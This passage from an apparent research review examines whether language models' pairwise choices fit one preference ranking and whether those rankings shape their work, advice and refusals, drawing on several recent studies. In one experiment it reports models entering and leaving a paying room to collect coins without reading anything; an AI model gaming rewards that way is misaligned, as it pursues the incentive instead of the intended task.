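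At α = 0.9, where the network is close to a lookup table, both outputs for comparisons with X fall to 0.05, while the output for Y+ against Y stays at 1. If the network chooses at random in proportion to its confidence, it will choose X about half the time against either Y or Y+, but will reliably choose Y+ over Y. Ordinary training therefore produces something very close to a gap. In this model, gaps come from memorising comparisons instead of generalising from them. Like the model's other results, this may not hold for agents that learn their features from scratch.

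Apart from work on language models, no one appears to have published a sweetening test on agents trained only with ordinary episodic rewards. Brown and Young's maze data could be used for one, since each of their agents met all 276 pairs of objects. One could look for objects X and Y that an agent reaches about equally often, and an object Y+ that it reaches before Y in at least 90 per cent of the episodes that end at either. If the agent has one ranking with noise, it should also reach Y+ before X at least 90 per cent of the time. If it has a gap between X and Y, the figure should stay much closer to 50 per cent. Each agent has thousands of possible triples, and some will look like gaps by chance, so one would have to choose the triples using half of the episodes and test them on the other half.

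## Whether language models' forced choices fit one ranking

A language model can choose between almost any two things an experimenter can describe, while a maze agent can only choose between objects in its maze. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models' choices are bound to be intransitive because of the way the models work. Experimenters have found far fewer cycles than chance would produce, but they disagree about how consistent the models are.

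### An argument that cycles are unavoidable

When a question has two possible answers, a language model's software can output the one with the higher next-word probability (greedy selection) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). Either way, the output depends on which answer is a likely continuation of the text. Goldstein argues that this is a different task from working out which option is better, and that it can't reliably produce the same consistency. His argument has four premises:

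1. The model answers each question in a separate prompt, so it can't see its earlier choices.
2. Its probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning that they reflect one view of the claims behind the words.
3. It is uncertain, so it spreads its probability over several rankings of the options.
4. It answers by greedy selection or by sampling.

Semantic coherence constrains a model's answers to related questions. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model answers "yes" with 40 per cent probability when asked whether A is true, and the same for B. To be semantically coherent, it must answer "yes" with 80 per cent probability when asked whether A or B is true. Under greedy selection, it then answers "no" to A, "no" to B and "yes" to "A or B", so its answers contradict one another.

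The same thing can happen with preferences. The middle column of the table shows Goldstein's example, in which the model divides its probability among four rankings. The right-hand column shows a different mixture of all six rankings.

| Ranking | Goldstein's mixture | A mixture with no cycle |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | 38.1% |
| A, C, B | 0% | 19.0% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 22.9% |
| B, C, A | 20% | 5.7% |
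| C, A, B | 20% | 9.5% |
| C, B, A | 20% | 4.8% |
| **Picks A over B** | 60% | 66.7% |
| **Picks B over C** | 60% | 66.7% |
| **Picks A over C** | 40% | 80.0% |

With Goldstein's mixture, greedy selection picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, as a majority of the three raters did. Anyone could then take the model's money by charging it a small fee for each trade. Goldstein suggests that people might one day use this to drain the resources of a dangerous AI system.

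### Where the argument falls short

Goldstein claims that a model is guaranteed to produce a cycle once it spreads its probability over enough rankings. The mixture in the right-hand column is a counterexample. It gives some probability to every ranking, and less to the most likely one than Goldstein's mixture does, but greedy selection still follows the order A, B, C. It comes from a Boltzmann-rational agent that picks options with probability proportional to weights of 4, 2 and 1, and the same method works for any number of options. Goldstein mentions Boltzmann-rational agents in a footnote but doesn't explore whether they fit language models.

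With three options, only one mixture in 16 produces a majority cycle if we choose the six percentages uniformly at random. The chance rises with the number of options. The argument shows that a model can have cycles under greedy selection, not that it must.

Sampling produces inconsistent answers whenever the model is uncertain. If a model with the right-hand mixture is asked once about each pair, its three answers form a cycle about 18 per cent of the time. But it picks A over B, B over C, and A over C more often than not, so its behavioural preferences are transitive and the cycles are noise. Someone who charges a fee for each trade could still make money from this noise.

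The premise about uncertainty is weaker for models trained on rewards. Goldstein points out that varied training text and penalties on extreme predictions make a model less likely to become certain. But if the reward is always higher for A than for B, reinforcement learning pushes the probability of choosing A towards 1, however often people disagree about A and B in the training text. Some models are very decisive. In the moral dilemmas of Wasson and colleagues, half of GPT-5.2's sets had a single order that the model followed with at least 90 per cent probability on each of the 21 pairs.

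Goldstein also accepts that a model could be consistent within one conversation, because it could see its earlier choices and stick to them. Like Thornley's policy for agents with preferential gaps, this protects the agent by giving it a memory. Goldstein describes the result as a separate agent for each conversation, possibly with different preferences. In this report's terms, the model's preferences could still be context-dependent.

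### Whether real cycles come from a mixture of rankings

Semantic coherence is easy to test, because a mixture of rankings limits how the probabilities for different pairs can combine. Suppose 90 per cent of the mixture ranks A over B, and 90 per cent ranks B over C. At least 80 per cent must then rank A over B over C, so the model has to pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. In general,

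P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

Goldstein's mixture satisfies this condition, since 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8. A model violates it if it always picks A over B and B over C but picks A over C only half the time, even though those choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

Wasson and colleagues collected 60 sets of choices, one for each combination of five models, six levels of severity and two presentation orders. For each set, they checked whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings of seven kinds of wrong could reproduce the model's 21 probabilities. They found such a mixture for only 13 sets.

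Their results table also shows that all 13 of these sets fit a single ranking, and that none of the 24 sets with a cycle fit a mixture. So the models' cycles apparently didn't arise for the reason Goldstein gives. He would still say that these models fell short of ideal rationality, because their probabilities weren't semantically coherent. The test may also be too strict for very decisive models, whose probabilities can miss the limits by a tiny amount. The paper gives the numerical tolerance only as a symbol, so it isn't clear how small a miss counted as a failure.

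The result also makes it harder to explain cycles by saying that a model combines several rankings, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* proposes, because a fixed combination would have passed the test. The explanation could still work if the ranking the model uses depends on the pair offered, but then its ranking would change with the context.

### Cycles among 500 outcomes

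The strongest evidence for a single ranking comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty or a devastating asteroid impact. They then asked each of 23 language models which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

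Asking about all 124,750 pairs would have been expensive, so the researchers chose the most informative ones. They started with a random selection of pairs and used the answers to fit a utility to each outcome. They then asked mainly about pairs whose outcomes had similar utilities and had appeared in few comparisons, refitted the utilities, and repeated these two steps.

Their utility model gives each outcome a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ instead of a single score:

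P(A,B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so the model can't represent a majority cycle. But it can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and their standard deviations are 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The model then picks A over B 92 per cent of the time but A over C only 74 per cent, because its valuation of C varies so much.

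Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fitted this description better. When Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes, the probability of a cycle fell sharply as models grew, to below 1 per cent in the largest, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. The larger models' values for lotteries were also closer to the average value of the possible prizes. A linear formula predicted the utilities from the models' internal activity, and its predictions were more accurate for larger models.

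The researchers also treat the larger models' greater decisiveness as a sign of complete preferences. But forced choices alone can't rule out preferential gaps. Ruling them out would take a sweetening test.

A cycle rate below 1 per cent is far lower than coin tosses would produce, but it is compatible with a good deal of randomness. Suppose an agent ranks all 500 outcomes but tosses a coin whenever two of them are within 40 places of each other. It chooses at random on 15 per cent of pairs, yet only 0.9 per cent of all possible triples are cyclic. Most triples contain an outcome ranked far from the other two, such as an asteroid impact alongside a kayak and a horse. The agent follows its ranking in both choices involving that outcome, so the triple can't be cyclic.

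### Cycles among seven wrongs

Wasson and colleagues found that only 36 of their 60 sets of seven wrongs fitted one order. This headline result looks much worse, but the test is strict, since each set contains 35 triples and a single cyclic triple makes the set fail. Random choices would fit one order in only 0.24 per cent of sets, so 36 out of 60 is far above chance.

The published list of violations allows a closer comparison with the 500 outcomes. It contains 39 cyclic triples out of 2,100, or 1.9 per cent. If cycles occurred independently at that rate, about 48 per cent of sets would contain at least one. The actual share was 40 per cent, because some sets contained several cycles.

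| Model | Sets that fit one order | Fit it with at least 90% on every pair | Sets that fit a mixture | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 3.3% |

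GPT-5.2's rate is in the same range as the rates of the largest models in the earlier study. The comparison is rough because the models, questions and methods differ, but the two studies conflict much less than the figures "below 1 per cent" and "36 of 60" suggest.

The moral dilemmas should also be harder to rank consistently. The researchers chose wrongs of similar severity for each set, with people's ratings differing by no more than about one point on a five-point scale. In one set, the wrongs include throwing rocks at cows, copying a classmate's exam answers and interrupting a mayor's speech. Many of these comparisons are close, so noise and wording can more easily change the choice.

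Only eight of the 60 sets followed one order decisively, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's choices fitted one order in nine of its 12 sets, but it never chose the higher-ranked option with at least 90 per cent probability on every pair in a set. A small change in the prompt might therefore reverse some of DeepSeek's choices.

### Which option comes first

Even a perfect ranking within one set may depend on the order in which the options were presented. Only four of the 30 cases that Wasson and colleagues tested gave the same result when they swapped the presentation order. Two were complete rankings, both from GPT-5.2. The other two were cycles among the same three wrongs, one from GPT-5.2 and one from DeepSeek. A cycle that appears in both orders is better evidence of a real cycle than a violation that appears in only one.

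Some of the changes were large. In one set, Grok ranked physical cruelty as the worst wrong and emotional cruelty sixth, but the two traded places after the swap. Both rankings were transitive, so a test with only one presentation order would not have detected the change.

A strong preference for one position could explain such near-reversals. Like the agent that always takes the first item in an alphabetical list, a model that always picks the first situation will appear to have a perfect ranking if every pair lists its situations in the same overall order. Swapping the situations within each pair will reverse that ranking. The paper doesn't say whether its original pairs followed a fixed order, but if they did, some of the 36 orderly sets may be orderly because of position.

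Averaging over both orders of a pair can remove the effect of position. Suppose the model leans towards X by 1 in log-odds, but coming first adds 3 to either option. It picks X 98 per cent of the time when X comes first and 12 per cent when X comes second. The average is 55 per cent, which correctly shows that the model leans towards X apart from position. If a model has a hidden score for each option, and coming first adds the same amount to either option in a given pair, the averages will reveal the right ranking.

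But the average doesn't describe what the model does in either order. A user has to present the options in one order, and in this example the order affects the answer much more than the options do. Mazeika and colleagues pool both orders to remove framing effects, so their utilities can be consistent even if many individual answers depend on position. Consistent utilities are evidence for an underlying ranking, but weaker evidence for one that holds across contexts.

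Averaging over different questions is riskier. Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over different examples of each kind of wrong. Four of the five models then appeared to have a moral ranking, each with physical cruelty first and disloyalty last. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture of rankings, though its choices on each separate set of examples did not. Only GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches the ranking from any of the model's own sets. Wasson and colleagues write that it matches none, but their table shows the same ranking at the fourth level of severity, in both presentation orders.

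For Llama 4, by contrast, averaging increased the number of cyclic triples. Its averaged probabilities contained 11, although none of its separate sets had more than five. Choosing by coin toss would produce about nine on average. Averaging can create cycles that no separate set contains, as pooling did for the agent with three changing rankings.

### Improving an option step by step

A model whose choices fit one ranking of a fixed list may not respond sensibly when an option improves. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with "value ladders", sets of seven versions of one outcome. A ladder about receiving a car, for example, might run from a car that barely starts to one in perfect condition, with the original statement in the middle.

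The researchers started from the same collection of outcomes as the 2025 study. They excluded outcomes without a clear property to vary and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write the other six versions of each remaining outcome. People reviewed the ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked whether each step was a real improvement. Of 146 ladders, 100 passed every check.

They then compared all seven steps of each ladder with 30 fixed statements from other ladders' subject areas. Each model saw each pair 20 times, 10 in each order. This produced a curve of seven win rates for each ladder and statement, or 3,000 curves per model. If the model is consistent, the win rate should never fall as the steps improve.

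The models almost always picked the better version when shown two steps of the same ladder side by side. GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99.0 per cent of the time, but only 41.3 per cent of its curves had no reversal. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of curves without a reversal, at 80.1 per cent.

A reversal violates strong stochastic transitivity. If the model prefers step T+ to the neighbouring step T, this condition requires it to pick T+ over the fixed statement S at least as often as it picks T over S. A reversal creates a majority cycle only if the win rate against S falls from above 50 per cent for T to below 50 per cent for T+. If T beats S 80 per cent of the time and T+ beats it 75 per cent, the majority choices still follow the order T+, T, S. If the figures are 55 and 45 per cent, the model prefers T+ to T, T to S, and S to T+. The share of curves with a reversal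 is therefore a poor guide to how many contain a cycle.

Most of the reversals seem to be small compared with the overall rise or fall of the curve. For each model, Ajayi and colleagues fitted the closest curve without reversals to the win rates. On average, this curve accounted for 93 per cent of the variation. They also found a statistically significant upward trend in 77 per cent of curves.

Chance can easily produce small reversals. If a model picks the ladder's option with a probability of 99 per cent at every step, and the 20 trials are independent, only 31 per cent of its curves will have no reversal, because even a drop from 20 wins at one step to 19 at the next counts as a failure. The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model's answers much more repeatable, so noise should have less effect than this, but a model can still fail the test through very rare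 slips.

If the model always answered the same prompt the same way, a win rate could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, and 50 would mean that the model was choosing by position. A fall from 100 to 50 would then show that position affects the choice when the improved option is offered but not when the original is. Only a fall from 100 to 0 would complete a clear majority cycle.

A model can also pass the test with a flat curve. If it always prefers ending a war to receiving a car, its win rate for the car will be zero at every step. This is consistent, but it is little evidence of whether the model responds to the car's condition. Opus 4.6's curves are notably flat. With reasoning, 80.1 per cent had no reversal but only 58.0 per cent had a significant upward trend, so at least 22 per cent passed without such a trend.

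The ladders could also be used for the sweetening test. If a model reliably prefers T+ to T but picks each of them over S about half the time, its choices fit the pattern of a preferential gap, provided the even split holds within each presentation order. Such a curve would pass the test for reversals but violate strong stochastic transitivity.

### Reasoning and model size

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with and without reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a question before answering. All figures in the table are percentages of curves.

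| Model | No reversal, without reasoning | No reversal, with reasoning | Upward trend, without reasoning | Upward trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |

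Reasoning reduced reversals in five of the six models, greatly in the GPT-5.4 family and only slightly in Opus and Nemotron. GLM-4.5 Hybrid had more reversals with reasoning. The share of curves with a significant upward trend fell in all six models, so some of the drop in reversals may come from flatter curves. For example, if reasoning leads a model to choose peace over any car every time, the resulting curve has no reversals but also no trend.

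Still, reasoning probably makes some choices more consistent. It can bring in relevant information that a quick answer leaves out, much as estimating the payoffs first almost eliminated the bias in the slot-machine experiments. The other two studies don't help separate these explanations, because Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off to read the probabilities directly, and Mazeika and colleagues' standard question allowed only a letter as the answer.

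Reversals didn't consistently rise or fall with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 with or without reasoning. Ministral 3B, a much smaller model that can't reason in this way, scored 58.2 per cent, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones might make their values more coherent, but they didn't test this.

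The two studies measure different things, so this result need not contradict the earlier finding that larger models are more consistent. On direct comparisons between steps of a ladder, scores in the GPT-5.4 family rose with size, from 95.8 per cent for Nano to 98.4 for Mini and 99.0 for the full model without reasoning. Ministral 3B had the lowest score, at 90.8 per cent. Larger models may make fewer mistakes on clear comparisons, and so have fewer cycles among varied outcomes, without getting better at keeping their win rates in order across seven small steps.

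The share of curves with no reversal also varied by subject. Without reasoning, it ranged from 38 per cent for personal freedom to 68 per cent for life and species. With reasoning, the shares for these subjects were 39 and 89 per cent. The researchers suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text, and that people disagree more about freedom and religion than about saving species. This is plausible, but a few badly written steps could account for much of the difference, because there were only three ladders about personal freedom, four about life and species, and one about religion.

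### Before and after fine-tuning

Only one comparison in these studies gives direct evidence on whether fine-tuning made the models more consistent. Ajayi and colleagues included a base version of GLM-4.5, which had been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Only 10.1 per cent of its curves had no reversal, compared with 79.5 per cent for the fine-tuned version without reasoning.

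Much of this gap may come from the scoring. The researchers scored the base model by the probabilities it assigned to the answers, instead of asking it to answer repeatedly. If the win rates come directly from those probabilities, they will almost never be equal, so even a fall of a thousandth of a percentage point counts as a reversal. The fine-tuned model can give the same answer in all 20 trials at two neighbouring steps, which produces a tie and passes the test.

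On measures that tolerate small reversals, the base model does about as well as the fine-tuned one. The closest curve without reversals accounted for 96.4 per cent of the variation in the base model's win rates and 95.7 per cent in the fine-tuned model's. A larger share of the base model's curves also trended upward, 87.4 per cent against 79.1. Much of the order in the fine-tuned model's choices may therefore come from learning to predict text, before any training on rewards.

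## Whether language models act on the rankings their choices reveal

A maze agent shows a preference by walking to an object, but when a language model is asked to choose between two outcomes and answers "A", neither outcome follows. Even if its answers fit one ranking, we learn little about how the model acts unless that ranking also predicts what it does when it isn't being asked to choose.

One way to test this is to infer a model's ranking of outcomes from pairwise questions, then give it a task and tell it that success will bring about one of those outcomes. If the ranking motivates the model, it should do better work for an outcome near the top than for one near the bottom.

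### Prizes the models had ranked

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran this test on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes came from four domains: saving the lives of people of various religions, saving the lives of people of various nationalities, saving the lives of animals of various species, and political policies. Zhou and Ackerman fitted a separate ranking for each model and domain, using much the same method as Mazeika and colleagues. On pairs left out of the fitting, the rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of choices on average, and each predicted at least 88.9 per cent.

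The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese. In one prompt, quoted in the accompanying post *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, the model enters an essay competition on whether cities should replace street parking with bike lanes. If its essay wins, a sponsor will fund a project that saves 60 giant pandas. A matching prompt sets the same essay but offers an outcome from the bottom third of the model's ranking instead of the top third.

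Three other language models compared the two pieces of writing without seeing the prizes. They judged each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. Zhou and Ackerman used the same procedure to compare other changes to the prompt. The table gives the percentage of untied comparisons won by the first prompt in each pair, with 95 per cent intervals for the overall figures.

| Comparison | Overall | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations |
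|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked prize | 51.2 (48.7–53.6) | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 |
| High-ranked prize or funding for a children's hospital | 48.6 (45.7–51.4) | 45.3 | 49.2 | 50.7 | 49.0 |
| Told to make the greatest effort, or not | 76.8 (71.8–81.8) | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 |
| Told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2 (57.1–65.7) | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 |
| Harmful prize or no prize | 40.5 (35.7–45.3) | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 |

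The high-ranked prize made no reliable difference to the work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The instruction to make an effort improved the work in 25 of them, and the "world-class" prompt did so in ten. In both of these comparisons, the prize was always funding for a children's hospital, and only the instruction varied.

The harmful prizes were causes that models had probably been trained to avoid, such as research into bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals before judging, and the remaining work was still worse than the work models produced when no prize was stated. The models therefore did process the line about the prize, at least when the prize was alarming.

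The texts changed in the same way. With the effort instruction, essays were 17 words longer on average and incident reports 66 words longer, and both used more rare words. Of the 59 features tracked across the four tasks, 88 per cent moved in the direction the judges liked with the effort instruction, compared with 52.5 per cent with a high-ranked prize, which is about what chance would produce.

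The high-ranked prize also didn't improve the essays when the models could reason first. Zhou and Ackerman also tried benchmarks with right answers. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, the models solved 57.7 per cent of problems when offered a high-ranked prize, 59.5 per cent when offered a low-ranked one and 57.3 per cent when offered none. But according to the post, a strongly worded appeal for effort didn't raise scores on that test either, so it is poorly suited to detecting the effect of a prize.

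### What an agent that wanted the prize would do

An agent with strong preferences might also do equally good work for high-ranked and low-ranked prizes. Suppose that effort *e* gives it a probability p(*e*) of winning, and that the prize is worth *u* more to it than nothing. If effort costs nothing, the agent maximises

p(*e*)*u*,

and the best choice is maximum effort for any positive *u*, however small. Saving one cockroach would be as good a reason to write well as saving 60 pandas.

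The effort instruction makes the result informative because a model already doing its best for every worthwhile prize couldn't have improved when told to try harder. Most of the models did improve, so they had not been doing their best even for a prize as worthwhile as funding for a children's hospital.

The formula also gives a reason to treat bad prizes separately, because the least effort is best when *u* is negative. This fits the poorer work for harmful causes. A fitted ranking doesn't show where good outcomes end and bad ones begin, because adding the same number to every utility doesn't change the predicted choices. In three of the four domains, even the lowest-ranked outcomes saved somebody or something. Only the policy domain included outcomes that a model might want to prevent, such as a national ban on abortion, which most of the models ranked lowest.

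There is a hint of an effect for policies. In the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps in utility, the high-ranked side won 57.3 per cent of untied comparisons. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* traces this excess entirely to policies. It attributes the excess to worse work for low-ranked policies, since work for high-ranked ones was no better than work for an unspecified prize. Over all the pairs, however, wider gaps didn't reliably increase the high-ranked side's chance of winning.

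A reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful prizes changed the models' work even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because a model might avoid helping a bioweapons programme even in a story it doesn't believe.

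### Advice, refusals and right answers

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute found a closer link between rankings and behavior. They asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between 72 possible donation recipients, two at a time. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should give money to. The two rankings were almost the same, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98 (where 1 means the same order). When the models divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 of the recipients, the amounts also followed their preferences, with correlations from 0.80 to 0.91.

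The first of these results arose partly because the two questions were similar. "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" both call for a pick from a pair, and the advice prompt included a statement that the decision was subjective, which may have led the model to use its own preferences. But giving advice is much of what language models do, and a user who followed this advice would send money to the recipient that the model ranked higher.

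Refusals are less relevant to the original question. Slama and colleagues sent each request for advice up to 100 times, until the model gave a usable answer, and counted the attempts. All five models refused more often when the recipients ranked low in their preferences, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. This doesn't prove that low preference caused the refusals, since controversy about an organisation might cause both.

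The link weakened when the models had to do a task well. The researchers asked them yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would earn a donation for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no reliable relationship. The differences were tiny. In one of the two models that did better for preferred recipients, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect in any model, but they compared only ten recipients and say they could have missed a small effect.

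### Rooms full of letters

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let three of Anthropic's Claude models choose what to do, whereas the experimenter chose the task in the experiments above. They asked each model open questions about what it would like to discuss, 100 times for each of three wordings. They then put it in a simulated building with four rooms of 20 letters each. One room held letters on the model's stated interests, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could read letters, change rooms or wait.

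In some sessions, the model had to pay to enter a room after the first four letters, from 20 coins for its interests down to 2 for criticism. In others, it received coins for entering, 2 for its interests and 20 for criticism. Each figure in the table covers ten sessions, and an even spread across the four rooms would be 25 per cent each.

| Model | Interests, no coins | Interests, entry fees | Interests, entry rewards | Criticism, no coins | Criticism, entry rewards |
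|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% | 19% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% | 13% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% | 24% | 49% |

Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 read more letters on their stated interests than of any other kind, while Sonnet 3.7 read from all four rooms about equally. The match between what the first two models said and what they read is encouraging, but both had named consciousness and understanding among their favourite subjects, so they might prefer philosophical letters to lists and coding problems whatever they had said beforehand. Giving each model another model's letters would help to show whether its stated interests guide its choices.

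The sessions with coins are harder to interpret. The models had 200 free coins and nothing else to spend them on, and a single fee of 20 coins let them read every letter in the room. A model that understood this could have acted on even a weak preference, so Opus 4's persistence doesn't show that its preference was strong. Sonnet 4 read fewer letters about its interests partly because it misunderstood the fee and got stuck in loops. When rooms paid rewards, some models went in and out of the room that paid the most to collect coins without reading anything.

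Sonnet 4's switch from its interests to criticism also isn't a preference reversal, because criticism with 20 coins is a different option from criticism alone. A model with one fixed ranking of letters and money could make both choices.

### Principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared general statements with particular decisions. They wrote 23 questions about principles, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, each in ten wordings. They then posed concrete cases, such as whether a driverless car should swerve into one person to spare five, and measured

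D = |P(principle in the cases) − P(principle when asked generally)|.

The average D was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 had a D of 1, meaning it always endorsed one principle in general and always followed the other in the cases.

A gap of 0.37 needn't involve a reversal, since a model that endorses a principle 95 per cent of the time and follows it 58 per cent of the time still follows it more often than not. Some of the cases also change the options. In one variant, the car hits two people to spare five, and someone may consistently accept one death to save five people but not accept two deaths to save five.

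Other questions aren't about the model's own preferences. One is about whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching case, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000, and picks between two women. A model could correctly describe what most people do and still have Peter do something else. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, objects to this role-play and to counting a forced choice of pronoun for a nurse or an engineer as evidence of gender bias. The study is good evidence that answers change with the framing, but weaker evidence that models break their own principles.

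What models say about themselves can be as unstable as how they behave. Tagliabue and Dung also gave models a questionnaire about their own well-being, scored from 42 to 294. Asking Opus 4 to put its answers in a code block raised its average score from 178 to 204. A mismatch between a model's statements and its behaviour may therefore come from instability in either one.

Economic games allow a fairer comparison because the model's moves involve choices between the same kinds of payoff as the questions. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences fitted only to the answers were used to predict choices in the last round of each game, when there were no later moves to plan for. The predictions differed from the results most consistently on the money the model earned for itself. For the partner's earnings and the effect on the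 environment, the mismatch depended on the game and the model.

### Why a ranking might not affect the work

The ranking might exist only in answers to questions about preference. Zhou and Ackerman lean towards this view when they conclude that the usual methods don't find desires that motivate behaviour. This view explains why the prizes had no effect, but it fits the donation advice, the refusals and the choice of rooms less well. The evidence better fits a weaker version, in which the ranking guides answers and choices that resemble the original questions and has less influence on other activities.

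On this account, a model's preferences may be context-dependent, but the essay experiments can't show that they are. Each prompt offered only one prize, so the model chose what to write but never chose between prizes. Evidence of context dependence would require a task in which the model's actions determine which of two outcomes happens, and the model brings about the one it had ranked lower. The mismatch in the games is closer to such evidence.

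Alternatively, the model may have preferences that hold across contexts, but training has taught it to work equally hard whatever the stake. Slama and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness does this, and it is what one would expect from an episodic objective. Suppose half of the training episodes mention a prize the model ranks high and half mention one it ranks low, and the reward is the quality of the work, *q*. Then

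J = ½*q*_high + ½*q*_low,

and doing worse for the low-ranked prize can only reduce J. The same training would reward following an instruction to try harder, and safety training would reward holding back on harmful requests. That matches most of the table of writing results. The preferences themselves need not change with the context here, because effort isn't a choice between the prizes.

This second account is harder to test, because a preference that never affects the work looks just like one that doesn't exist. Slama and colleagues propose comparing models with different amounts of helpfulness training. If this training suppresses the effect of preferences, models that received less of it should show a larger effect. They also suggest that the rankings may be learned associations too shallow to affect behaviour much, in which case reducing helpfulness training would make no difference.

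Finally, the measurements may be too weak to detect an effect. In Zhou and Ackerman's main comparison, the judges declared a tie in 54 per cent of the 8,400 pairs, which leaves about 138 decided pairs for each model and task. After the correction for 28 comparisons, a model would have had to win roughly 64 per cent of those pairs to count as a positive result. The pooled result is much more precise. Its interval ends at 53.6 per cent, so any average advantage is probably less than a seventh of that from the effort instruction. The study could still have missed a difference as small as the one in the reading questions. A null result from too weak a test is not evidence for or against context dependence.

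The studies could not plausibly have missed a large effect on writing through weak measurement, and the advice results are hard to explain if the rankings exist only in one question format. Training for equal effort is consistent with both results, though none of these studies varied the training to check. The post concludes that seemingly misaligned preferences found by paired choices are likely not a safety concern. That conclusion is too broad if models give advice that follows their rankings, because a model can favour one group over another in its recommendations without writing a worse essay.

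## What happens to consistency where inconsistency is penalised

The maze agents' choices mostly fitted one ranking, although nothing in their training penalised inconsistency. Other experiments have penalised it, both in people and in language models. The penalty can come from a trader who exploits the learner's contradictions, a training loss that rises when its answers conflict, or a competition in which contradictions lose games.

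Practice alone can make choices more consistent, so an experiment on the effect of a penalty needs a comparison group that gets the same practice without it. The experiment also needs to test choices that the penalty never covered, since a learner may only memorise the answers that avoid the penalty.

### Money pumps in the laboratory

Many of the human experiments concern preference reversals, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) used a safer bet with an 81 per cent chance of winning £4 and a long shot with a 19 per cent chance of winning £18. With bets like these, many people choose the safer one but put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite reversal is much rarer.

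Suppose someone prefers the safer bet but prices it at £3 and the long shot at £5. A trader can sell them the long shot for £5, exchange it for the safer bet, and buy the safer bet back for £3. The person now has £2 less and no bet.

If the prices reflect preferences, this person's preferences are cyclic, because they prefer the long shot to £4, £4 to the safer bet, and the safer bet to the long shot. But people's prices may not match what they would choose. Loomes and colleagues cite evidence that many reversals occur because people overprice the long shot. Someone might price it at £5 yet choose £4 over it. Such a person's choices can be transitive, and the contradiction is between two contexts, naming a price and choosing.

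Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, forced people to make losing trades of this kind when their choices and prices conflicted. According to Loomes and colleagues, people who faced the same bets again and lost money at every reversal quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also learned to avoid exploitation on pairs of bets they had not seen before.

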